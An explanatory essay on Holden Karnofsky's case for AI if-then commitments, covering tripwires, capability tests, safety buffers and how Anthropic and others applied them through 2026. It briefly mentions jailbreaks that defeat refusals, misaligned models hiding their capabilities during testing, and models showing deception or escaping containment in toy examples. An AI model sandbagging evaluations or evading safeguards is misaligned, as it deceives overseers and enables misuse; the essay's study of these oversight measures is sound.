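# Holden Karnofsky's case that if-then commitments on AI can rely on early capability warnings

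## What if-then commitments are and why Karnofsky backed them

An if-then commitment is a pledge or rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has dangerous capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer must delay release or further development until they are. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk who now works at the AI company Anthropic, helped develop the idea in 2023 and argued for it in essays up to early 2025. He thought such commitments can work even if no one knows when a dangerous capability will arrive, because tests can show that a model is getting close to it.

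In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Karnofsky uses the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and few of them want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone able to use it. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire" and the protections it requires "risk mitigations."

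The example commitment requires two protections. The first is to stop users from getting weapons advice from the model. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals, and in 2024 Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem. The second is to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so even a jailbreak-proof chatbot would give no protection once a thief had copied its weights. Under Karnofsky's version of the commitment, a developer who cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

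The developer runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out how near it is to the tripwire. These range from quick sets of questions on biology and chemistry to slow, costly laboratory studies in which novices attempt, with the model's help, harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones.

### Origins and interests

Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalled that AI companies at the time wanted to look responsible, and that the group wanted a commitment that would do some good and that companies might adopt. They came up with the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published company policy that ties protections to capabilities. METR's *Responsible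 Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which made the case for these policies in September 2023, credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

Anthropic published the first such policy that same month. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish their own policies before a summit in France in early 2025. Each promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk, to monitor how close its models came to them, and not to build or release a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below them.

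Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they asked major AI companies to make such commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

Karnofsky has never been a neutral party, as he has acknowledged. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and in 2023 and 2024 he disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and he co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. In 2024 he was a visiting scholar at Carnegie, which published most of his essays on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's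 husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*. According to the profile *Holden Karnofsky* from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he focuses there on designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

One reader of Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), a forum post on whether to pause AI development, asked how far these interests explained his support for RSPs over an immediate pause. The question was fair because a rule that lets development continue until a test gives a bad result suits an AI developer, but answering it would not show whether the tests work.

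### The premises

Karnofsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but his essays yield five premises:

1. Nobody can reliably say when AI models will have a given dangerous capability.
2. Tests can show that a model is still far from a tripwire.
3. A developer who acts before a model reaches the tripwire still has time to put protections in place, or to stop.
4. Strong protections take years to build, so planning has to start earlier still, from rough forecasts.
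5. People who disagree about when the capability will come can still agree on what should happen if it does.

The evidence that nobody can predict when AI will gain a capability consists largely of failed predictions. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) drew this evidence from benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models. The researchers who created MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, expected the AI methods of the day to need new breakthroughs to reach human level. With only minor changes in method, scores soon rose far beyond the most aggressive predictions that specialist forecasters had registered in a contest. GPQA, released in November 2023, had 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled outsiders got 34 percent,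 even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Four months after its release, a model scored 59.5 percent, and OpenAI's o1 beat the experts later in 2024.

Karnofsky granted that benchmarks can overstate progress. Their designers tend to pick problems that current models can nearly do, so a fast rise in scores is partly to be expected, and a high score may not carry over to real work. In all his examples, progress also came sooner than forecasters expected. That doesn't quite show that timing is unknowable, since a forecaster could respond by making every predicted date earlier. Still, a safety plan based on the experts' dates would have come too late.

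The premise about distance from a tripwire depends on inferring from poor results on easy tests that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Most evaluations in 2024 set the model a task strictly easier than the feared one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to coach a novice through the whole project, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, warned that as models improved, results on easy tests would stop being either reassuring or clearly alarming, and he proposed much harder "limit evaluations" for that stage. The inference also assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance. The record of surprises supports the premise about forecasting but weakens this one, because if models can overtake the experts within a year of a hard test's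 publication, a finding that a model is still far from a tripwire soon becomes outdated.

Acting early matters because nobody can take back stolen weights. Karnofsky pointed out in *We're Not Ready* that a stolen model that looks harmless may become dangerous later, as people find better ways to fine-tune it or give it tools. So he wanted the commitment to take effect when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, leaving a safety buffer before it reaches the capability itself.

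A developer also can't improvise the protections once a warning comes. Karnofsky wrote that information security could take years to build up, and he would not put a timeline on breakthroughs in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Forecasts can help with this preparation, because a company that expects tripwire capabilities in some number of years can work backwards to the staff and research it needs now. Karnofsky's argument began with distrust of forecasts, but this use depends less on their accuracy. If a forecast is wrong, the developer pays for protections too soon or has to wait for them, but a test result still triggers the commitment.

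There is some evidence, though only from inside Anthropic, that commitments concentrate effort in this way. Anthropic's policy required a level of protection called ASL-3 for models that might help novices make weapons of mass destruction. The company said that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of reaching ASL-3 by the time it had such models. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the security team said it could not meet the policy without more staff, and that it then got them.

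The idea was politically attractive because people who disagreed about when a dangerous capability would arrive could still agree on the condition. Someone who expects the weapons capability next year can expect strong protections then, while someone who thinks it will never come can expect to pay for little beyond the tests. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulation to work the same way, with requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows. METR pitched RSPs both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, with the proviso "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". That proviso matters because people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a given model has met it.

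Karnofsky's case rests mainly on examining the model that exists today and judging whether it is close to the tripwire or well short of it. The case needs only rough forecasts of when models will gain a dangerous capability, and it doesn't need proof that a particular model already has one. For weapons, such proof would mean something close to letting novices try to make them with the model's help. Judging how close a model is becomes hardest once it does well on the easy tests. At that point, its developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but nobody can show that it is high.

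### How much he claimed

Even Karnofsky's claims about detection were modest. In the Carnegie Endowment primer he judged that the best models of 2024 were not close to the weapons tripwire, but wrote that it would "probably never be possible to fully rule out" tripwire capabilities in a given model. Tests may miss what a model can do, and later improvements may add to it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably exclude one. This is a problem for if-then commitments, which are routinely used to clear models as safe to build on, and it is why Bengio and colleagues called for large safety margins. METR was unsure that anyone could build measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

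Karnofsky also wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be developed well enough to contain them, though they might help. He did not expect voluntary pledges to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he thought that regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to follow.

Karnofsky himself preferred something much stricter. In *We're Not Ready* he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent, if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause, with regulation halting work on more capable general models, on the chips most useful for large training runs, and on algorithms that would speed up the development of such models. The pause would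 end only when it was clear how to continue with negligible risk of catastrophe. That would require a science of AI good enough to guarantee that people would quickly spot early warning signs of capabilities they could not yet contain. If-then commitments depend on the same ability from the start, and in 2023 he thought the world did not yet have it.

But most people did not share his views. Some found the risks far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Karnofsky thought all of them could accept a pause under stated conditions, and he presented it as a compromise.

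### Racing to the brink

People who want AI development stopped now object that if-then commitments amount to racing to the brink and hoping to stop. They argue that a company close to a tripwire will have more money at stake than ever and rivals just behind it, and that its warning will be a test result its own staff can dispute. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, also objects to where people draw the line. A commitment written in 2020 might have called for a halt once models showed signs of deception, broke out of containment in a toy example, or acted to some degree as agents. The post argues that models have since met such conditions, and that developers should do now what they would have promised then.

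Karnofsky's answer was about political feasibility. He feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one. It might bind only some countries, or it might cover large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would jump once the ban ended. He still thought it would probably be good to have a US law against training runs larger than those of the day, with broad public support and the aim of keeping it in place until someone could bound the risks. He also wrote that people who agree that certain conditions justify a pause can still think others do too. He thought the most valuable step was to get people to accept that a pause needs preparation at all, and that they could revise the conditions later.

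This answers the charge that Karnofsky passed over a better option. It is a much weaker answer to the charge that companies will not stop, and his later remarks make that charge harder to dismiss. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked him what observed capability would lead Anthropic to halt. Speaking only for himself, he said that no capability threshold would decide it. He would stop if there were concrete signs that a model able to do unlimited harm was also malign. Otherwise, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, given how rivals and governments were likely to react. METR's original design had already allowed for that consideration with an escape clause.

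### Early release and iteration

Other critics found the commitments too vague to bind anybody. The first versions were rough. OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind based its list of critical capabilities on what it called preliminary analysis. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defended this as the way technology companies build products. They release a minimum viable product, a first version just good enough to use, then see what goes wrong and revise it.

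Karnofsky contrasted AI with industries where regulators know what they are looking for. In nuclear power, they can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. In medicine, they can ask for trials that use health measures chosen in advance. With AI, there were no past incidents of the feared kind to count and no dangerous model to study, and by the time such a model existed, the danger might exist too. A mature science of AI risk could take decades. He therefore argued that the realistic alternative to a vague commitment was to put off risk management until the risks were much clearer.

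Karnofsky suggested that critics judge companies less by the rigour of their policies than by how often they revised them, and by whether they listed open questions and eventually resolved them. He acknowledged that companies had made few public revisions by the end of 2024, and that many had no policy at all. Revising policies also created a problem, because outsiders valued them as promises. When a company rewrites a promise, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or has found the promise too burdensome. In July 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he was surprised to see people treat a revised policy as a betrayal, and that revision had become painful in a way that neither he nor METR had envisioned.

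## Setting a tripwire and a safety buffer

By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a list of capabilities that would call for stronger protections, but none had explained how it arrived at its list. In his December 2024 sketch of tripwires, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing them:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability, widely released without special protections, would endanger society at large.
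2. Keeping that risk low could take protections that are hard to build.
3. Without those protections, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description of the capability is clear enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test of it that anyone could run in practice.
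5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky asked for protections that are hard to adopt because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks at all plausible. The damage criterion excludes harms that society would adapt to soon enough. If AI made fraud much easier, he reasoned, banks might respond to the early cases by investing in detection before the losses grew too large.

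His first three candidates were the abilities to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, to bring states with moderately funded weapons programmes up to the level of top experts, and to give such states the cyber capabilities of a leading intelligence service. The other three were the abilities to find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster, to make professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

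Some of these meet the damage criterion much better than others. For weapons, Karnofsky could point to the trillions of dollars in output lost to the Covid-19 pandemic. For software flaws, he cited the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion in damage. He conceded that the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker, and he put no figure on the harm from persuasion. His estimates came from rough calculations with collaborators and conversations with experts, and nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats.

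A tripwire can also be far more specific than the ones the companies wrote. Google DeepMind wrote of "significantly enabling a non-expert", and OpenAI of "meaningfully improved assistance". In the notes to his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gave illustrative figures for the weapons adviser. The user has a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and has about $50,000 and six months. With the model's help, the user's chance of success is better than 10 percent. From these figures, a tester can work out whom to recruit, how long to give them and what success rate should count as an alarm. Choosing the figures also involves judging how much risk is acceptable, so Karnofsky expected developers and regulators to adjust them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no equivalent. Its threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic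 technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

### Choosing the tests

A direct test would give two groups of novices the same search engines, textbooks and basic equipment, and give one group the model as well. It would then check whether the group with the model succeeded reasonably often and did better than the other. Nobody could run this experiment, because the participants would be making weapons.

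The Carnegie Endowment primer then describes tests that people can run. Researchers can set novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work, shortened to save time. They can also have a human expert take the model's place and advise novices through a messaging service. This shows where advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for quick automated tests. If novices fail even with an expert's advice, a model that only matches the expert is less dangerous than supposed, which could weaken the case for the tripwire. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

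Only a model's failure on these easy-to-run tests is informative, because a model that answers every question may still be unable to work out why a novice's attempt has gone wrong. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its Claude 3 models in 2024. It deliberately set a low threshold so that a pass would lead to expert review instead of a finding of danger.

Once models pass the simpler tests, developers need the limit evaluations, which Karnofsky restricted to tests that developers could run and use within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire safe task of equal difficulty. For cyber operations, experts of the kind a mid-level state employs would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. For persuasion, specialists would try to change votes at a lower cost per vote than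 television advertising or canvassing, and a randomised trial would check whether they had succeeded. Limit evaluations also help people design simpler tests, since any task a model must be able to do to pass a limit evaluation can serve as one.

A model that passes a limit evaluation might still lack the tripwire capability, because it could succeed under controlled conditions without raising the risk in the real world. But there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky wrote that "one should arguably assume a strong possibility" that the model has the capability, and act accordingly, even if the protections are burdensome.

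Up to this point, a developer can accept Karnofsky's argument simply by accepting what the tests show. The rule for limit evaluations adds precaution, because it requires the developer to err on the side of protection when the evidence runs out. The case for it is that an unnecessary protection wastes money and delays the model, while a missing one could lead to a catastrophe on the scale of the damage criterion. Someone who puts a higher value on the benefits of a delayed model could agree about every test result and still reject the rule. The rule applies only after the hardest practical test, so not every good exam score is a reason to halt.

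### The arithmetic of the buffer

Limit evaluations are too slow to repeat throughout training, so a developer also needs quicker tests that trip early. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvements in method. It tracked this through measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would trip well before a model became dangerous.

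If the tests would first trip at an effective compute level of T, the feared capability lies at 6T. A model tested just below T does not trip the tests. If the next test comes only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the developer notices the problem just under 4T, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 before 6T.

The time that leaves depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, growth by a factor of r takes log r / log g years. If it grew tenfold a year, for example, growth by a factor of 1.5 would take about 64 days, and the full sixfold buffer would last about nine months. At a hundredfold a year, growth by a factor of 1.5 would take about 32 days.

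With steady tenfold annual growth, the three-monthly tests would catch the model earlier, by the time it reached about 1.8T. The fourfold gap matters when a single large training run makes the jump, because the developer may then have less time than the yearly average suggests. A run that adds computation evenly and reaches 6T after 90 days passes 4T on day 60. Unless it stopped the run, the developer would have a month to complete the tests and respond. Anthropic promised to pause training in such a case if the protections were not ready.

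A later improvement in prompting or fine-tuning can use up the margin without a new training run. Suppose the improvement is equivalent to doubling the model's effective compute. A model at 4T would then perform like one at 8T, which is past the danger point. If the tests had caught the model at T, the same improvement would have taken it only to 2T.

The main assumption here is that dangerous capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute. If the ability to coach a novice appears abruptly at 3T, the developer may discover it only after the model already has it. Effective compute may also be a misleading measure, since steady improvement in predicting text need not bring steady improvement at a particular dangerous task. And someone has to know that the tests trip sixfold below the danger point, which requires working out how much effective compute would produce a capability that no model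 yet has.

Anthropic tied its sixfold safety buffer only loosely to scores on its 2023 test for autonomous abilities. The provisional version had five tasks, each meant to take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the tripwire if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50 percent mark to provide the buffer but did not show that a model scoring 50 percent was a factor of six from danger.

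A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that it might need quantitative predictions in future. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

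### From fixed multiples to judgment

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer required. Instead, it asked staff to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities, and to make a positive case that the model was far enough from each threshold. It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but lengthened the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

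The version in effect since July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly released models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

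On a calendar schedule, faster progress means more growth between reports. At tenfold growth a year, six months allows about a 3.2-fold increase, less than the old fourfold trigger. At hundredfold growth a year, it allows a tenfold increase, more than the entire old buffer. Anthropic can test more often than it publishes Risk Reports, but the extra analyses have to make up for the longer gap, and they are triggered when Anthropic itself judges that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous.

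Google DeepMind defines its safety buffer by what the buffer should achieve. Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical capability level, its term for a tripwire. A 2025 version of its framework gave these tests an "alert threshold". Google DeepMind (2025) describes early warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment and says that it applies protections before models reach the critical levels. The approach remained in place in 2026, and in April of that year the company added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Enough notice is the right aim, since the protections need to be ready in time. But an outsider cannot tell from the aim alone whether the notice will be long enough.

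OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023, which Karnofsky quoted in the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, set a shorter test interval than Anthropic's. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Combined with Anthropic's sixfold buffer, testing at every doubling would leave a factor of three in the worst case, or about 174 days if effective compute grew tenfold a year. For additional margin, OpenAI promised to have stronger security ready if it reached "high" risk or expected to. Acting on that expectation depends on predicting when capabilities will arrive, which Karnofsky thought nobody could do reliably.

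### Why the margin may be smaller than it looks

If testers get less out of a model than a determined user could, the warning comes late. This problem, known as elicitation, has come up in practice. Claude 3 Opus did worse than its predecessor on some experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps.

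Karnofsky's reply was to give skilled researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they could from a model. OpenAI's 2023 framework went further and included tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with safeguards removed. Such work makes a failed test better evidence that a model lacks a capability, but Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. It also warned that a more advanced, misaligned model might conceal its capabilities during testing. In that case, failing an easy task would no longer show that the model couldn't do it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its weapons assessment.

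Even a thorough test cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model allowed for gains from further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training, but only with the best techniques known at the time. Regular retesting is a reasonable answer for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add protections or withdraw the model if a new method makes it more dangerous. It can do neither for a stolen copy or a model whose weights it has published. The buffer for those must cover every improvement people make for as long as the copy remains useful, and three doublings would take even a model at T to 8T. A buffer large enough for offering a chatbot may therefore be much too small for releasing its weights.

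Models also now pass many of the easy tests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations to address this problem, but they take longer. If a trial gives participants six months, as in his weapons example, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a new model at the end of the trial could have about three times the effective compute of the tested model. The result would still be informative, but the developer would need an additional margin to apply it to the new model.

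A buffer protects only against dangers that someone has thought to test for. Karnofsky accepted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important risks might be ones nobody had listed. But he argued that many threats call for the same protections, so strong security for model weights would probably help against unforeseen threats too. He also chose some tripwires as early signs of wider abilities. For instance, a model that can automate AI research might soon be able to do research in other fields.

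That is a good argument for securing the weights but a weaker one for safeguards on ordinary use, because a developer cannot train a model to refuse a kind of help that nobody has recognised as dangerous. The companies' lists also still differ. The main thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy cover two kinds of weapons development, automated research, and misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems. The last was not one of Karnofsky's six candidates. These thresholds do not cover cyber operations or persuasion, while Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon for both cybersecurity risks and harmful manipulation.

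## Judging whether a tripwire has been reached

AI has since come close enough to three of the capabilities on Karnofsky's 2024 list to test his claim that warnings arrive in time. The three are weapons advice, hacking and automated AI research, and Anthropic had to interpret the warning in each case.

### Weapons advice

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, the protections it had tied to models that might help novices make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that any of its models could do this. Karnofsky later explained that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

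In February 2026, more than nine months later, he wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had put significant effort into the question, including a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were not yet published.

Such evidence is hard to get, probably because showing that a model has raised the risk takes far more people than showing that a weaker one is below the tripwire. Karnofsky's illustrative tripwire is a better than 10 percent chance that a novice succeeds with the model's help. If thirty novices try a harmless task of equal difficulty and all of them fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 10 percent. But if novices succeeded 5 percent of the time with search engines and textbooks, and the model doubled this to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, possibly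 working for months, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the period when nobody can show that the risk is low or that it is high. He admitted in 2026 that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line", early enough to keep companies from imposing significant risk yet late enough that a campaign for global action would have a realistic chance. He now expects that a developer's safety case would fail long before anyone had evidence that would persuade a sceptical government.

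The ASL-3 decision can be read as a success for if-then commitments. Anthropic's policy called for protections even without proof that a model was dangerous, and the company put them in place. It risked wasting some money and effort so that it would have acted in time if its models were dangerous. Karnofsky recommended the same precaution for a model that passes a limit evaluation, but Anthropic applied it on weaker evidence.

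The less flattering reading is that the warning was too unclear to persuade anyone else to act. METR originally designed the escape clause on the assumption that a developer invoking it could tell the authorities about an immediate catastrophic risk. Anthropic could not honestly have reported such a risk on the evidence it had in early 2026.

The first reading seems right for protections that one company can manage on its own. For more demanding measures, such as a long halt, the second reading matters more, because a halt by one developer does little if its rivals carry on.

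Even a timely trigger helps only if the protections work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

### Hacking

The warning about hacking was clearer, but it came later in a model's development. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Because the model already existed, the company could still control who used it but could no longer act before the capability arrived. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still had no main threshold for hacking, and the restriction appears to have been more a judgment about one model than the result of a published tripwire.

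The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but found it less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Karnofsky's tripwire covers both abilities, since it refers to a dramatic acceleration in the discovery of valuable flaws, exploits, or combinations of them. His limit evaluation would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measure how much faster they worked. A release restricted to defenders could produce similar evidence if they report what they find.

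A seven-month jump can use up most of a buffer sized from past trends. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have lasted about nine months if effective compute grew tenfold a year. If hacking ability had risen in step with effective compute, one model seven months ahead of trend would have left about two months of that buffer. A developer testing every three months could use up the rest before its next test.

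How to repair the buffer depends on whether the jump was a single step or the start of a faster trend. After a single step, the developer can measure again and restore the old margin from the new level. On a faster trend, every future buffer of the same size lasts less time. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the length of task that models can complete had been doubling about every 6.5 months, and would now double every one to two months if it had sped up in proportion to the jump in general capability. A buffer of two doublings would then last two to four months instead of thirteen.

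In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered two single-step explanations, that Anthropic had merely been catching up or that it had benefited from a one-off rise in computing power. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. It said this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

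Past trends had already led one careful forecaster to underestimate AI progress in 2026. In January, the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that the long-run trend implied this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she had raised her own guess to 24. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

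The measurement was also becoming less useful. METR's task set had too few hard tasks left, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to place a model precisely within a safety buffer.

### Automated AI research

A model would cross Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research if it could do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or if it led, by any mechanism, to dramatically faster progress in AI capabilities than in 2022 to 2024. The leading teams in that period had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and he reasoned that a model able to replace them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might become so fast that every other kind of danger arrived before anyone had prepared for it.

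Karnofsky suggested testing models on tasks taken from researchers' real work, and also watching for acceleration in AI progress as a whole. The second method can detect a speed-up that no single task would reveal, but only once the speed-up has begun.

Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) defined the dangerous capability as AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress here means better algorithms, data and methods, as opposed to more computing power. The early warning would be a doubling in the speed of software progress, measured as three years' worth of progress in 18 months and plausibly due to AI. If the computation a company needed to train a given model had been halving every year, the warning would be an eightfold reduction in 18 months.

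A doubling gives little notice if AI jumps straight to a tripling, so Forethought added a second warning sign, a test of whether AI could do many research tasks on its own. A company that saw either sign should pause unless it already had very strong protections, including security against state-backed thieves.

Task-based tests were the first to stop being informative, because by the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's models did so well on most of them that the scores could no longer distinguish levels of ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to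 such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain of this in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

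METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But they found that the public report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up the same month. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

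METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

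The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders who looked only at released models could also reach a different view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public data fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend.

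### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress seen before AI contributed much to AI research. To reach the threshold, the company must observe or expect that rate, and AI must be a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

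In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

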